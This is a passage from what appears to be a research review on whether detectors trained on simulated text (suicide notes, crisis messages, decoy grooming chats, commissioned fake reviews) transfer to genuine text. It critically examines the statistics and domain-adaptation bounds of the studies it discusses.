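Bennell and colleagues then tested whether better cues would help. They gave Canadian undergraduates ten genuine and ten simulated notes from the Los Angeles set and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how confident they were that each was simulated. In the first study, 25 students received no guidance. Another 25 were told that genuine notes tend to have shorter sentences and more positive affect, and saw both measurements printed under each note. The second study split 97 students into four groups, each given more training than the last. The researchers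 compared the students with a statistical rule based on the same two cues.

| Judge | Training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, untrained | None | .49 |
| Study 1, trained | The two cues | .50 |
| Study 2, group 1 | None | .45 |
| Study 2, group 2 | The two cues, and advice to ignore all others | .57 |
| Study 2, group 3 | As group 2, plus worked examples and feedback | .64 |
| Study 2, group 4 | As group 3, plus a cut-off for each cue | .55 |
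| Statistical rule | Fitted to the other 46 notes | .73 |

In the first study, knowing the cues made no difference, apparently because students also kept using other cues. In the second study, advice to ignore those other cues helped, and examples with feedback helped more, although even the students who received feedback did not follow the advice completely.

The cut-offs undid much of the improvement. Group 4 learned that a note is probably simulated if its sentences average 11 words or more, or if it contains two or fewer expressions of positive affect. But the genuine notes in the full set average 13.4 words per sentence, so the first cut-off would mark a typical genuine note as simulated. The two cut-offs also contradicted each other on about 40% of the notes. One note, for example, averaged 16.21 words per sentence, which suggested it was simulated, but had four expressions of affection,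 which suggested it was genuine.

When the two cues conflict, the statistical rule weighs one against the other. It starts at 0.57, subtracts 0.10 for each word of average sentence length and adds 0.29 for each expression of positive affect. A score above zero suggests that the note is genuine. The conflicting note scores 0.11, so the rule narrowly classifies it as genuine.

Bennell and colleagues recommend that investigators generally prefer such a rule to human judgement, once it has been validated on recent notes. Their evidence that it is better is weaker than it looks. They report a standard error of .02 for the rule's AUROC, but with only ten notes of each kind it should be roughly .11, which leaves a plausible range from about .5 to .95. Counting every note 25 times, once for each student in a group, would give about the figure they report. The test was also not fully independent,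 because Jones and Bennell had picked the rule's two cues by analysing all 66 notes, even though the researchers fitted the rule only to the 46 outside the test.

### The Polish notes

The Polish collection of genuine notes, counterfeits and other letters is far larger than the Los Angeles set, but Piasecki and colleagues used it to test a program rather than human readers. They improved the program most by building dictionaries of the word meanings typical of each class of text. So information about content can help an algorithm, even though the emotion labels did not help in Cincinnati. The Polish researchers had many more notes, and their dictionaries covered much more than emotion.

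The task was to distinguish genuine notes from counterfeits and from other writing. To learn that distinction, a classifier needs examples of both genuine notes and counterfeits. The result is therefore evidence of how accurately a classifier can tell genuine notes from counterfeits after training on both. It can't show whether a detector trained without genuine notes would recognise them. Testing that would require training a detector on only counterfeits and ordinary letters, then measuring how many genuine notes it recognised.

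### Do readers and simulators share the same wrong picture?

The poor performance of human judges matters for anyone who relies on readers to approve or label simulated text. If the writer and the reader share a mistaken idea of how suicidal people write, the reader will accept text that reflects it as realistic, and a detector trained on that text will learn the same mistake.

The note studies clearly support one part of this argument. Untrained students, police officers and psychiatric trainees all performed at about chance in telling genuine notes from simulated ones, so approval from similar readers is almost no evidence that a text resembles genuine writing. This would be true even if the readers and the simulators had completely different ideas about suicide.

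It is less clear how often readers mistake simulated notes for genuine ones. The accuracies that Pestian and colleagues report combine this mistake with the opposite one. On a set that is half genuine, for example, a reader would score 50% by calling every note genuine or every note fake. The students' AUROCs don't give this rate either, because they don't depend on a particular threshold for calling a note genuine.

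There is only limited evidence that readers picture genuine notes the way simulators do. In their second study, Bennell and colleagues asked the untrained group of about 25 students whether each of nine features was more typical of genuine notes, simulated notes or neither. The table compares the group's answers for seven of these features with Jones and Bennell's measurements.

| Feature | Students who said "genuine" | Students who said "simulated" | Measured in the 66 notes |
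|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason | 88% | 4% | No significant difference |
| Blames outside causes | 76% | 4% | No significant difference |
| More verbs of mental process | 52% | 16% | No significant difference |
| More positive affect | 52% | 32% | More in genuine notes |
| Gives instructions | 44% | 40% | More in genuine notes |
| Longer sentences | 32% | 20% | Longer in simulated notes |
| Longer note | 24% | 28% | Genuine notes longer |

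Bennell and colleagues conclude that untrained judges used some cues, such as reasons and mental verbs, in the wrong direction. Jones and Bennell's measurements don't support these examples, because neither feature differed significantly between the two kinds of note. Sentence length and total length were the only cues for which more students chose the wrong direction than the right one, and nearly half thought each of those made no difference.

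The students seem to have struggled mainly because they concentrated on features common to both kinds of note. Most students expected a genuine note to give a reason, and most of the volunteers had given one. The two groups did share this expectation, but it was accurate, because most genuine notes also gave a reason. Ioannou and Debowska cite a related argument by McClelland, Reicher and Booth that genuine notes also draw on ideas about suicide that are common in society. A suicidal person has grown up with the same ideas as everyone else, so a familiar phrase such as "I've had enough" isn't proof that a note is simulated.

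A shared mistake is more likely with notes that contain little emotion. Matykiewicz and colleagues collected 866 genuine notes from around the United States and used an algorithm to group them, together with online discussion posts, by the words they contained. The notes repeatedly fell into two main groups, one with words such as "love", "forgive" and "hope", and the other with words such as "bank", "check" and "notify". The practical group made up between 32% and 43% of the notes, depending on which posts the researchers included. In one example, the writer mentions painful arthritis, lists the money available for a funeral and gives a phone number for the office to notify. Someone who expects despair might not think to write such a note, and might doubt it as a reader. However, these studies did not compare how readers judged practical and emotional notes.

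The studies also don't compare the beliefs of writers and readers directly. The simulators were Los Angeles men writing in the mid-twentieth century, and the students were young Canadians, mostly women, more than fifty years later. In a better test, one group of people would both write notes and judge notes by others, to show whether simulators who share their assumptions fool them most easily.

The choice of participants may have made the task harder. The volunteers who wrote the simulated notes had all passed a mental health screening. To avoid causing distress, Bennell and colleagues excluded students who had attempted suicide, had witnessed a suicide or an attempt, or knew someone well who had attempted or died by suicide. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that people with little experience of suicide were judging notes by others who also had little. Readers who have been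 suicidal themselves might do better.

Experienced clinicians did better, at 71% and 61%. The trainees scored 51%, so the skill may take years of practice to develop, but only 16 professionals took part in the two tests and all read the same 66 notes. A clinician who scored 61% and made mistakes equally often on both kinds of note would accept about four in ten simulated notes as genuine. This is a reason for caution when developers ask clinicians whether simulated chatbot users seem realistic.

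Training might make other readers more reliable, since the students in group 3 reached .64. However, the cues they learned came from comparing simulated notes with genuine ones, so a team with no genuine text could not have worked out which cues to teach.

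## What the note studies imply for a detector

Pestian and colleagues' algorithms learned to reject simulated notes. A crisis detector trained on simulated text instead learns to find such text and to reject ordinary text, such as questions about homework or recipes. Its training data contains no genuine crisis text.

A detector trained on simulated notes may still recognise genuine ones, even if a classifier can distinguish the two. The detector learns to separate simulated crisis text from ordinary text, so it will work if genuine crisis text falls on the crisis side of that boundary, however else it differs from the simulations.

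### A model with two features

Suppose a program scores every text on two features, hopelessness and practical instructions. The scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary text averages 0 on both features. Simulated crisis text averages 3 on hopelessness and 0 on practical instructions, because its writers express despair but leave out details such as where to find the insurance papers.

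A detector trained on equal numbers of these texts will flag anything that scores above 1.5 on hopelessness. It will ignore instructions in the text because they don't help separate the two groups. It catches 93% of simulated crisis texts and flags 7% of ordinary ones, the same false positive rate as the baseline trained on real text. The table shows the results for genuine text in two scenarios.

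| Average of genuine text | Accuracy of the best classifier at telling genuine from simulated | Recall of the simulation-trained detector | Recall of the real-trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2): less hopeless than the simulation | 89% | 50% | 84% |
| (3, 2.5): equally hopeless | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Separability is the same in both worlds because genuine text is 2.5 standard deviations from simulated text in each. Recall differs because it depends only on the hopelessness score, the one feature the detector uses. If people in crisis sound as hopeless as the simulators imagine, the instructions they write don't reduce recall, although a detector that used those instructions would do slightly better. If they sound half as hopeless, the detector misses half of them. Lowering the threshold would then be a poor remedy, since restoring recall to 93% would mean flagging half of all ordinary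 texts.

More extreme worlds than these two are possible. If genuine text averaged (0.5, 0), it would also be separable from the simulation with 89% accuracy, and the detector would catch only 16% of it. If genuine text averaged (5.5, 0), with people in crisis sounding far more hopeless than the simulators, the detector would catch nearly all of it.

The inference in the other direction is safer. A detector's recall on genuine text can differ from its recall on simulated text by at most twice the margin by which the best possible classifier beats 50% at telling the two apart. If that classifier reaches 60% accuracy, the gap is at most 20 points. At 89% the gap can be almost 80 points, which rules out very little. Because the limit depends on the best possible classifier, the fact that most readers of the notes performed at chance doesn't establish that the texts are alike. Pestian and colleagues'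 best algorithm was 78% accurate according to their abstract, which already allows a gap of 56 points (48 if the 74% in their results table is right). A better algorithm might show that a wider gap is possible.

A team also needs genuine text to measure separability. If it has some, it can measure the detector's recall on that text directly. Fifty genuine crisis texts would be enough to tell a recall of 50% from one of 93%.

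### The bound on error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from the data it learned on, the source, to different data, the target. In words, the error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus a measure of how far apart the two sets of data are, plus the error that would remain even for the best single classifier for both. In symbols:

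εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, and εₛ and εₜ are its error rates on the source S and the target T. Any two classifiers of the permitted type, such as two straight-line rules, disagree on some share of S and some share of T. The value of d is twice the largest difference between those shares across all possible pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on S and T that any one classifier of that type can reach. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty in estimating d from samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

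Let h\* be the best joint classifier. On the target, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½d, and their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The proof also shows where the slack comes in. The only disagreement that matters is the one between h and h\*, but d is the gap for the worst pair of classifiers anyone could choose. For the two-feature model, with straight-line rules and equal numbers of crisis and ordinary texts, every term can be worked out:

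| | Source error | ½d | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine text less hopeless | 7% | 39% | 22% | 68% | 28% |
| Genuine text equally hopeless | 7% | 39% | 12% | 58% | 7% |

Both bounds exceed the 50% error of a coin toss. They are true, but a developer who calculated them would learn almost nothing about which world the detector was in. Ben-David and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on reviews of other products and tested them on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well over one half, and they warned readers not to read their plots of the bound as numerical estimates of the true error. More distant sources did produce higher error, as the bound predicted.

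For crisis text, λ is the most awkward term. Ben-David and colleagues ignored it in their experiment because it was negligible for product reviews, but they note that estimating it requires labelled target data, and that anyone with enough labelled target data would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. A more refined bound in *ODD* (2025) uses unlabelled target data to measure the distance but still contains λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, gives the underlying reason. If a kind of target text never occurs in the source, two different ways of labelling it fit the training data equally well, so no method that learns only from the source can guarantee low error under both. For example, if no simulator ever wrote a calm note about bank accounts, nothing in the training data determines whether the detector should flag one.

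The bound also concerns overall error, which is a poor guide to recall when crises are rare. If one conversation in 200 is a crisis, a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.5%.

Separability may still be useful as a warning sign, but researchers who have compared it with actual performance disagree about how useful it is. *Domain Divergences* (2020) reviewed many measures of distance between sets of text and found that even simple ones based on word frequencies reliably indicated how much performance would drop. *UDALM* (2021) found no correlation between the distance and performance on the target, and its most accurate method barely reduced the distance. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) found that the correlation varied by task and was stronger where the drops were larger, which may explain some of the disagreement.

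How well a classifier can tell synthetic text from real text can also depend heavily on how much text it is given. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that a language model distinguished whole synthetic reviews from real ones with 93% accuracy, but single sentences with only 60%. Each sentence carried a faint trace of synthetic style, and the traces added up over a full review. For a detector that reads one chat message at a time, the gap between simulated and genuine text might therefore be much smaller than a comparison of whole conversations suggests. The detector might also ignore the style altogether if it is unrelated to risk.

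### Do people in crisis sound less distressed than expected?

Which of the two worlds is closer to the real one depends on how strongly the writing of people in crisis shows the features a detector has learned to detect. Most detectors presumably learn to detect distress, so the worry is that genuine text shows less of it than the training text.

Leavitt and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They compared 38 suicide notes with 38 samples each from blogs about depression, suicidal thoughts and food, using a program called LIWC that counts words in categories such as negative emotion and death. The notes used less distressed language than the blogs about depression and suicidal thoughts, and more words of positive emotion than any of the three groups of blogs. (The paper's title also claims less distress than in cooking blogs, but its abstract reports lower distress only against the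 other two.) A detector trained to recognise suicide risk from blogs about depression and suicidal thoughts could well give the notes low scores, as in the world where recall is 50%.

But the people writing about depression and suicidal thoughts were not simulating anything. They were writing for strangers in an online community, presumably often to describe how bad they felt, while many of the note writers were saying goodbye to their families. The comparison therefore shows a difference in genre (the kind of text, its readers and its purpose) and can't show how simulation affects writing.

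Other studies have kept parts of the genre constant. Kelly (2025), in *Mixed Methods Analysis of User Engagement, Linguistic Indicators, and Psychological Associations*, analysed 10,646 posts by 4,087 users of a single online forum about suicide. Goodbye posts had a more positive tone and referred more to the future than posts venting distress. Both kinds of post shared a platform and readers, so neither can explain the difference, but the purpose of the post could. Handelman and Lester (2007) compared notes by 20 people who died with notes by 20 who survived an attempt. Hirschmüller and Egloff (2016), in *Positive Emotional Language in the Final Words Spoken Directly Before Execution*, report that positive words made up 5.32% of the notes by those who died and 3.55% of the notes by those who survived. The average in ordinary blogs was 3.72%. Handelman and Lester did not publish how much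 the notes varied within each group, so it is hard to say how reliable the gap is with groups this small.

All of that writing was genuine too. It suggests that a detector could miss people who have stopped venting and started saying goodbye, even if it was trained entirely on genuine posts.

To isolate the effect of simulation, researchers need genuine and simulated texts of the same kind. The Los Angeles notes meet that condition, and the genuine ones contained somewhat more positive affect even after allowing for their length. Goranson (2018), in *Dying is Unexpectedly Positive*, made a similar comparison for terminal illness. The genuine texts were 597 blog posts that patients with cancer or ALS, a fatal nerve disease, wrote in the last three months of their lives. The simulated ones came from 45 people recruited online, who each wrote one post while imagining that they had terminal cancer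 and only months to live. Negative-emotion words made up 2.25% of the simulated posts and 1.70% of the genuine ones, but the share of positive words did not differ significantly. Human raters also found the patients' posts less negative. Two groups of online raters found them more positive as well, but a group of trained research assistants found no significant difference in positivity.

So people imagining their own death do seem to exaggerate the gloom, at least in this case, but the gap is a modest 0.4 standard deviations. In the two-feature model, lowering genuine text by that much on hopelessness would reduce recall from 93% to 86%, which is a noticeable loss but far less severe than the 50% case. The calculation is only a rough guide because a real detector uses far more than one category of words.

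The result has weaknesses. Goranson's main statistical test treated the 597 posts as independent even though only 25 patients had written the blogs, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The patients also wrote week after week, and some of their posts may have been about trivial things, while each volunteer wrote only one post imagining they were dying. The study also looked at terminal illness rather than suicide. A dying patient may have come to terms with a death they did not choose, and there is no particular reason to expect the same feelings in a suicidal person who messages a chatbot.

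Genuine notes also vary too much for a single average to describe them. Matykiewicz and colleagues, who found an emotional group and a practical group among 866 notes, also tested whether an algorithm could separate the notes from online discussions of guns, religion and politics without being told which was which. It did so almost perfectly, identifying about 97% to 98% of the notes. Genuine notes therefore have many features that distinguish them from ordinary text, though political arguments from the early 1990s are an easy contrast. But a detector trained on simulated despair might not use those features. If it caught 93% of emotional notes but only 50% of practical ones, and practical notes made up 40% of the total, its overall recall would be 76%, and most of the people it missed would have written calmly about money and funerals.

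### Genuine notes as training data for Reddit

If genre matters this much, detectors trained on genuine text should also do badly on text of a different genre. In *Words of Suicide*, Shrestha, Akrami and colleagues (2021) trained detectors on genuine suicide notes and then tested them on suicidal posts from Reddit.

Shrestha and colleagues used 193 genuine notes and 27,136 other texts, mostly from blogs, discussion forums and social media. They set aside a fifth of the material for testing and built three detectors. The first was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that used word frequencies. The second was RoBERTa, a language model that they adapted to the task. The third was a hand-built marker model based on 11 word lists, on subjects such as reasons for suicide, social connections and anger. For each list, they used the training data to set the cut-off that best separated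 notes from other texts. A text's risk score was the percentage of the 11 markers it showed.

| Detector | Notes caught, of 38 | Other texts flagged, of 5,419 | Suicidal Reddit posts caught, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 89% | About 0% | 56% |
| RoBERTa | 97% | About 0% | 70% |
| Marker model | 90% | 4% | 88% |

RoBERTa missed only one note in the first test, but it missed more than a quarter of the Reddit posts. The marker model did about equally well on both, so Shrestha and colleagues chose it for Edwin, an online risk-assessment tool.

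One plausible explanation is that the trained models learned the vocabulary of suicide notes in detail, including much that is peculiar to notes, whereas 11 broad word lists left less room for such detail. If so, that would be a good argument for simple detectors when the training text differs from the text they are used on. But the experiment can't establish this explanation, for several reasons.

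The biggest problem is that the test posts resembled text the models had been trained to reject. Shrestha and colleagues deliberately included 1,022 posts from a forum where people describe suicidal despair in the training set's negative examples, so that the models would learn to distinguish a suicide note from other expressions of suicidal feeling. The negatives also included 1,210 posts from a forum for incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, and 2,954 posts from Reddit. The 89 test posts were suicidal messages by incels on Reddit, so they resembled all three groups, and the models may have missed some of them because of this training. A classifier trained to reject one kind of suicidal writing is a poor test of whether that writing is detectable, and the reversal of classes in the note studies creates a similar problem.

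The comparison between the detectors is also uneven. The marker model flagged 4% of the other texts, while the trained models flagged almost none, so it may have caught more Reddit posts simply because it flags more of everything. Lowering RoBERTa's threshold until it also flagged 4% would have made the comparison fair, but the paper reports no such test. And since all 89 Reddit posts were suicidal, a program that flagged every text would have scored 100%. The 4% can't be used as a false positive rate for Reddit, because it comes from a broad mix of websites, and ordinary posts by unhappy incels might trigger the markers much more often. Even on the original test set, where notes were about 0.7% of the texts, only 12% of the texts the marker model flagged were notes.

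It is also unclear how many of the 89 posts came from people who went on to attempt suicide. A Reddit user had collected the posts, and Shrestha and colleagues had no descriptive data on the people who wrote them. Daly and Laskovsov (2022), in *Goodbye, My Friencels*, studied 80 posts from the same collection and found that they discussed planned attempts, failed efforts to cope and the effects of the suicide on others. This content is alarming, but it is evidence from the text alone, which is much weaker than the deaths behind the 193 notes.

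Even with these limits, the experiment shows why a failed transfer should be interpreted cautiously. RoBERTa's recall fell by 27 points although every crisis text in its training data was genuine. If the researchers had trained it on simulated notes and seen the same fall, they could easily have blamed the simulation. Measuring how much simulated training data reduces a detector's performance requires two training sets that match in genre as well as topic, such as simulated and genuine forum posts, with both detectors tested on further genuine posts from the same kind of forum.

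## Staged text in two other fields: child grooming and fake reviews

Developers of detectors for child grooming and fake online reviews face the same shortage of real text and have trained on staged text instead. Some researchers in each field later obtained real text. Those studying reviews used it to test detectors trained on staged text and compare them with a baseline trained on real text. Those studying grooming have mainly used it to measure how staged conversations differ from real ones.

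### Adults posing as children

In grooming, an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse the child. Most software for detecting it in online chats was trained on data released for a 2012 research competition in text analysis, run by a group called PAN. The grooming chats in that data came from the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose adult volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms and helped the authorities convict the people who approached them.

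According to *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021), the organisers built the rest from ordinary chats on internet relay channels and the chat site Omegle. These included sexual conversations between consenting adults, which made the task harder. The organisers started a new segment whenever a conversation paused for more than 25 minutes and dropped segments of more than 150 messages. Of the resulting 222,000 segments, 2.58% came from grooming chats. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, a paper by one of the competing teams, reports that the training portion had 97,671 users, 142 of whom the organisers had labelled as offenders.

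PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* lists 16 entries for the task of identifying offenders. The best scored 0.93 on a version of F1 that gives extra weight to precision, the share of flags that are right. The second task was to find the lines that best revealed the offender's behaviour. The best score there was 0.48, on a version of F1 that favours recall, the share of relevant lines found. The teams had no guidelines on which lines counted, which may explain part of the difference. Vogt and colleagues later trained BERT, a language model, on a reworked version of the data. Their best detector caught 96% of grooming segments, and 82% of its flags were right. They warned that their models were not ready for real use.

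The offenders' messages in these chats are genuine, written by real offenders who believed they were talking to a child. Volunteers played the children. Only the grooming chats contain a volunteer, so a detector that reads both sides could score well by recognising volunteers rather than offenders. Chats between volunteers and harmless strangers would expose that shortcut, but the dataset has none. Giving the detector only the offender's messages would remove the most obvious clue, but the volunteer would still influence those messages because the offender is replying to the volunteer.

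Convictions are better evidence for the labels than a reader's opinion, but they aren't independent of the chats, which helped to secure them. Perverted Justice also posted chats only after a conviction, so the collection probably favours conversations explicit enough to use in court.

### Decoys, police officers and real victims

*Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims* (Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz, 2021) compared 60 chats with offenders, 20 each from Perverted Justice volunteers, police officers posing as minors, and real victims. The volunteers' chats averaged 1,425 lines, the victims' 523 and the officers' 257. The officers' average is probably too low because their records rarely covered the whole exchange.

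They also coded each chat for 14 features. Six differed significantly between the groups, and all six were most common in the volunteers' chats. The clearest difference was in whether anyone mentioned the gap in age, which happened in 95% of the volunteers' chats and 90% of the officers' but only 35% of the victims'. Adults running a sting need proof that the offender knew the other person was under age. Real victims often knew the offender already, so there was less reason to mention it. Only two of the six differences, including the one for age, would remain significant after a strict correction for 14 tests. One annotator coded 51 of the 60 chats alone, so some of the smaller differences may also reflect that person's judgement.

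The adults posing as children also pressed offenders to state their intentions plainly, which real victims seldom did. The offenders were real, but this pressure may have made their messages more explicit. A detector trained on stings could therefore come to rely on explicit statements that are less common when the child is real. Police and volunteer chats also differed from each other, so a developer could not use a single correction for the effect of an adult posing as a child.

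In *Are You a Cop?*, Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2024) later compared police chats with those of real minors to learn what makes offenders suspicious. An offender who suspects a sting no longer writes as they would to a child, so even the offender's messages in police chats may be unnatural in places. Ringenberg's dissertation, *The DVL in the Details*, adds that decoys and police officers are not allowed to initiate contact, a restriction that real children don't have.

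None of these comparisons involved training a detector. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) comes closest to a test. In that study, researchers evaluated classifiers separately on chats with real victims, police officers and decoys. They attribute the differences in performance between the groups to differing amounts of coded language. However, the classifiers graded the severity of risk within grooming chats rather than separating grooming from ordinary conversation, so the result can't show how many real cases a detector trained on decoy chats would miss.

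Lack of access explains much of this gap. Vogt and colleagues knew of only one detection study that had used real grooming chats, taken from an online game for children, and its data are not public. A 2025 review, *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming*, found that few studies had used anything other than the PAN data or Perverted Justice chats. Psychologists have obtained real cases more often. Of 32 journal articles on grooming that Ringenberg and colleagues reviewed, 16 drew on cases with under-age victims. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) warns that training on stings may lead to inaccurate generalisations, and that current models neither measure nor allow for the differences between groups.

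Grooming data and simulated crisis text are most alike in how the actor's purpose affects the conversation. A volunteer in a grooming chat has to obtain evidence, and a clinician playing a suicidal patient in a test has to make the risk visible before the exercise ends, so both have a reason to make the conversation more explicit. The grooming data are still better than most simulated crisis text in one respect, because the groomer, the person the detector must find, wrote their own messages.

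### Paying people to write fake reviews

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, wanted to detect reviews written to mislead customers, but nobody had a reliable collection of them. They paid 400 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to write one. Each worker imagined working in a hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, positive review that seemed to come from a guest. For honest reviews, Ott and colleagues took 400 five-star reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor. They matched the two sets for length and left out reviews by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake.

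The best classifier, which relied mostly on single words and pairs of words, was 89.8% accurate on hotels it had not seen in training. As in the suicide notes, the genuine text was more concrete. Honest reviewers wrote about the bathroom, the floor and the location, while the paid writers more often mentioned a husband or a vacation. Unlike in the note classifiers, the simulated text stood in for what the classifier was meant to find, as it does in a crisis detector trained on simulated text.

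Ott and colleagues also asked three students to judge 160 of the reviews, and the students were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time. The researchers took this low accuracy as a sign that the fakes were convincing and therefore worth studying. A developer who asks readers to approve simulated crisis messages uses much the same reasoning.

### The test on Yelp

The review site Yelp uses a secret algorithm to remove suspicious reviews from its main listings, but leaves them open to public view. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, treated the filtered reviews as fake and the others as honest, then applied Ott and colleagues' method to them. The accuracy people usually quote, about 68%, down from about 90%, comes from a classifier retrained on Yelp reviews, so it is a baseline for training on real reviews rather than a measure of transfer.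 The researchers reported the transfer test separately, and its results were much worse.

The table gives their results for positive hotel reviews with single words as the features. Each test set was half fake and half honest.

| Fake reviews in training | Honest reviews in training | Tested on | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' | TripAdvisor | More of the same | 87.8% | 89.4% |
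| Filtered by Yelp | Yelp | More of the same | 67.6% | 78.1% |
| Crowdworkers' | TripAdvisor | Yelp, same 20 hotels | 52.8% | 31.0% |
| Crowdworkers' | Yelp | Yelp, same 20 hotels | 54.5% | 35.1% |
| Crowdworkers' | Yelp | Yelp, other hotels | 52.7% | 32.3% |

About 20 points of the fall in accuracy from 88% to 53% occur even when the classifier trains on Yelp's own reviews, so they reflect a harder task or worse labels. The other 15 points or so come from training on staged fakes. That loss may be a little smaller, because the precision and recall in the paper imply accuracies of 54% to 58% on a balanced test set, slightly above those reported.

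Recall alone exaggerates the gap between the two classifiers. The Yelp-trained classifier caught 78% of the filtered reviews but also flagged about 42% of the honest ones. The one trained on the original crowdworker data caught 31% of the filtered reviews and flagged about 23% of the honest ones. Moving its threshold would have raised its recall, but its two rates were so close that false alarms would have risen almost as fast.

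As with the suicide notes, how convincing readers found the staged text was a poor guide to its value for training detectors. The students could hardly tell the staged fakes from honest reviews, yet those fakes were nearly useless for training a detector to find fake reviews on Yelp.

### Why accuracy fell

Mukherjee and colleagues blame the crowdworkers. Someone earning a dollar knows little about the hotel and has no stake in whether anyone believes the review, while a commercial faker knows the business and wants to persuade. They supported this explanation by measuring how far the vocabulary of fake reviews departs from that of honest ones:

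KL(F‖N) = Σ F(w) log₂ [F(w) / N(w)]

Here F(w) is the word w's share of all words in fake reviews, N(w) is its share in honest reviews, and the sum runs over every word. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when both sets of reviews use each word equally often, and words that are common in fakes but rare in honest reviews increase it most. Swapping F and N gives a different number, so the researchers also used a symmetric version. It came to 0.274 for the crowdworkers' reviews and 0.125 for comparable hotel reviews on Yelp. They concluded that Yelp's fakers used mostly the same words as honest reviewers but overused a few, such as "nice", "price" and "stay".

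The word frequencies behind this analysis look wrong. They imply that "stay" appears about once in 170,000 words of honest hotel reviews, which is hard to believe. They also imply that "we" appears about five times in all 400 crowdworkers' reviews, but the one fake review Ott and colleagues print as an example uses it five times. The divergences probably contain a counting error. The classification results don't depend on the divergences, and the classifier trained on the crowdworkers' reviews closely reproduced Ott and colleagues' accuracy, so the finding that it failed to transfer still holds. The explanation based on effort and knowledge is plausible but has lost most of its direct support.

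A different explanation is that Yelp's filter makes mistakes. Yelp accepts that the filter catches some honest reviews, and it presumably misses some fakes. If 27% of the labels in each group were wrong, a classifier that was really 88% accurate would appear to be about 68% accurate, so bad labels alone could account for the first 20 points. They can't account for the rest so easily, because the crowd-trained classifier was tested against the same labels and would also have scored about 68% if it were really 88% accurate.

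The filter's mistakes may also be systematic. Mukherjee and colleagues reached 86% accuracy when they added information about reviewers' behaviour, such as how many reviews they posted in a day and how far their ratings departed from other people's. They argue that honest customers are unlikely to behave in these ways, so the filter must be reasonably reliable. But they also suspect that the filter uses behaviour to make its decisions. If it does, those decisions would match such behaviour whether or not the reviews were fake. A classifier trained on Yelp might then learn the writing style of the people Yelp tends to filter, which it could not learn from crowdworkers' fakes. Researchers would need fake reviews identified without a filter to settle the matter.

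### Reviews whose authors confessed

Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020), in *Fake opinion detection*, used press reports to identify fake book reviews. Four authors had admitted buying praise for their books on Amazon, and a professional reviewer had publicly described her work. The researchers counted as fake all five-star reviews of those authors' books and everything the professional had written, which gave them 776 reviews. For comparison, they took 776 reviews of classics and of books by writers too famous to need paid praise. They then commissioned 1,552 fake reviews from crowdworkers, one for each review they had collected, about the same book.

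The next table shows how three classifiers performed on the authentic reviews. All used only features of the text.

| Fake reviews in training | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Honest reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 776 authentic fakes | 89.6% | 85.7% | 6.6% |
| Crowdworkers', about the same books as the authentic fakes | 75.8% | 64.4% | 12.9% |
| Crowdworkers', about the same books as the honest reviews | 50.8% | 37.4% | 35.7% |

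The honest reviews in training came from the same collection in all three cases. In the second row, the crowdworkers wrote about the books whose authors had bought reviews, so the classifier could learn titles and names. A review that mentions the thriller writer John Locke, one of the four authors, is probably fake in this collection, however it is written. A developer would not normally know in advance which books had fake reviews. In the third row, the crowdworkers' reviews and the honest ones were about the same books, so the classifier had to learn from the writing itself, and what it learned did not help it recognise the bought reviews.

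The 89.6% baseline is generous because the authentic fakes and the honest reviews also concern different books. Almost all the fakes gave five stars, compared with 63% of the honest reviews, so enthusiasm alone may also have helped to tell them apart. Some honest readers must also have given the four authors' books five stars, and the collection labels their reviews as fake. It is therefore unclear how well any classifier could do on this collection from writing style alone. A fair baseline would need honest and bought reviews of the same books, but nobody knew which reviews of the suspect books were honest.

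In a further experiment, a classifier trained to distinguish the bought fake reviews from crowdworkers' fakes about the same books was 85.9% accurate. Yet the classifier in the second row, which was trained on those same crowdworkers' reviews, still caught nearly two-thirds of the bought fakes. Training on one kind of fake therefore partly transferred to the other even though the two could usually be told apart, but book titles may account for most of that transfer.

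Fornaciari and colleagues also tried training on genuine text with rough labels. They labelled all 6,759 reviews in their Amazon collection by three signs: whether another review appeared within two days, whether the reviewer used a real name and whether Amazon had a record of the purchase. One way of combining the signs gave labels that agreed with the known cases 69% of the time, and a classifier trained on those labels was 72.2% accurate, compared with 50.8% for one trained on staged reviews without the help of book titles. But the classifier could also use the three signs directly, and the other three ways of combining them gave accuracies of only 45% to 52%. A developer without known cases would have struggled to pick the best combination.

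### Reviews written by language models

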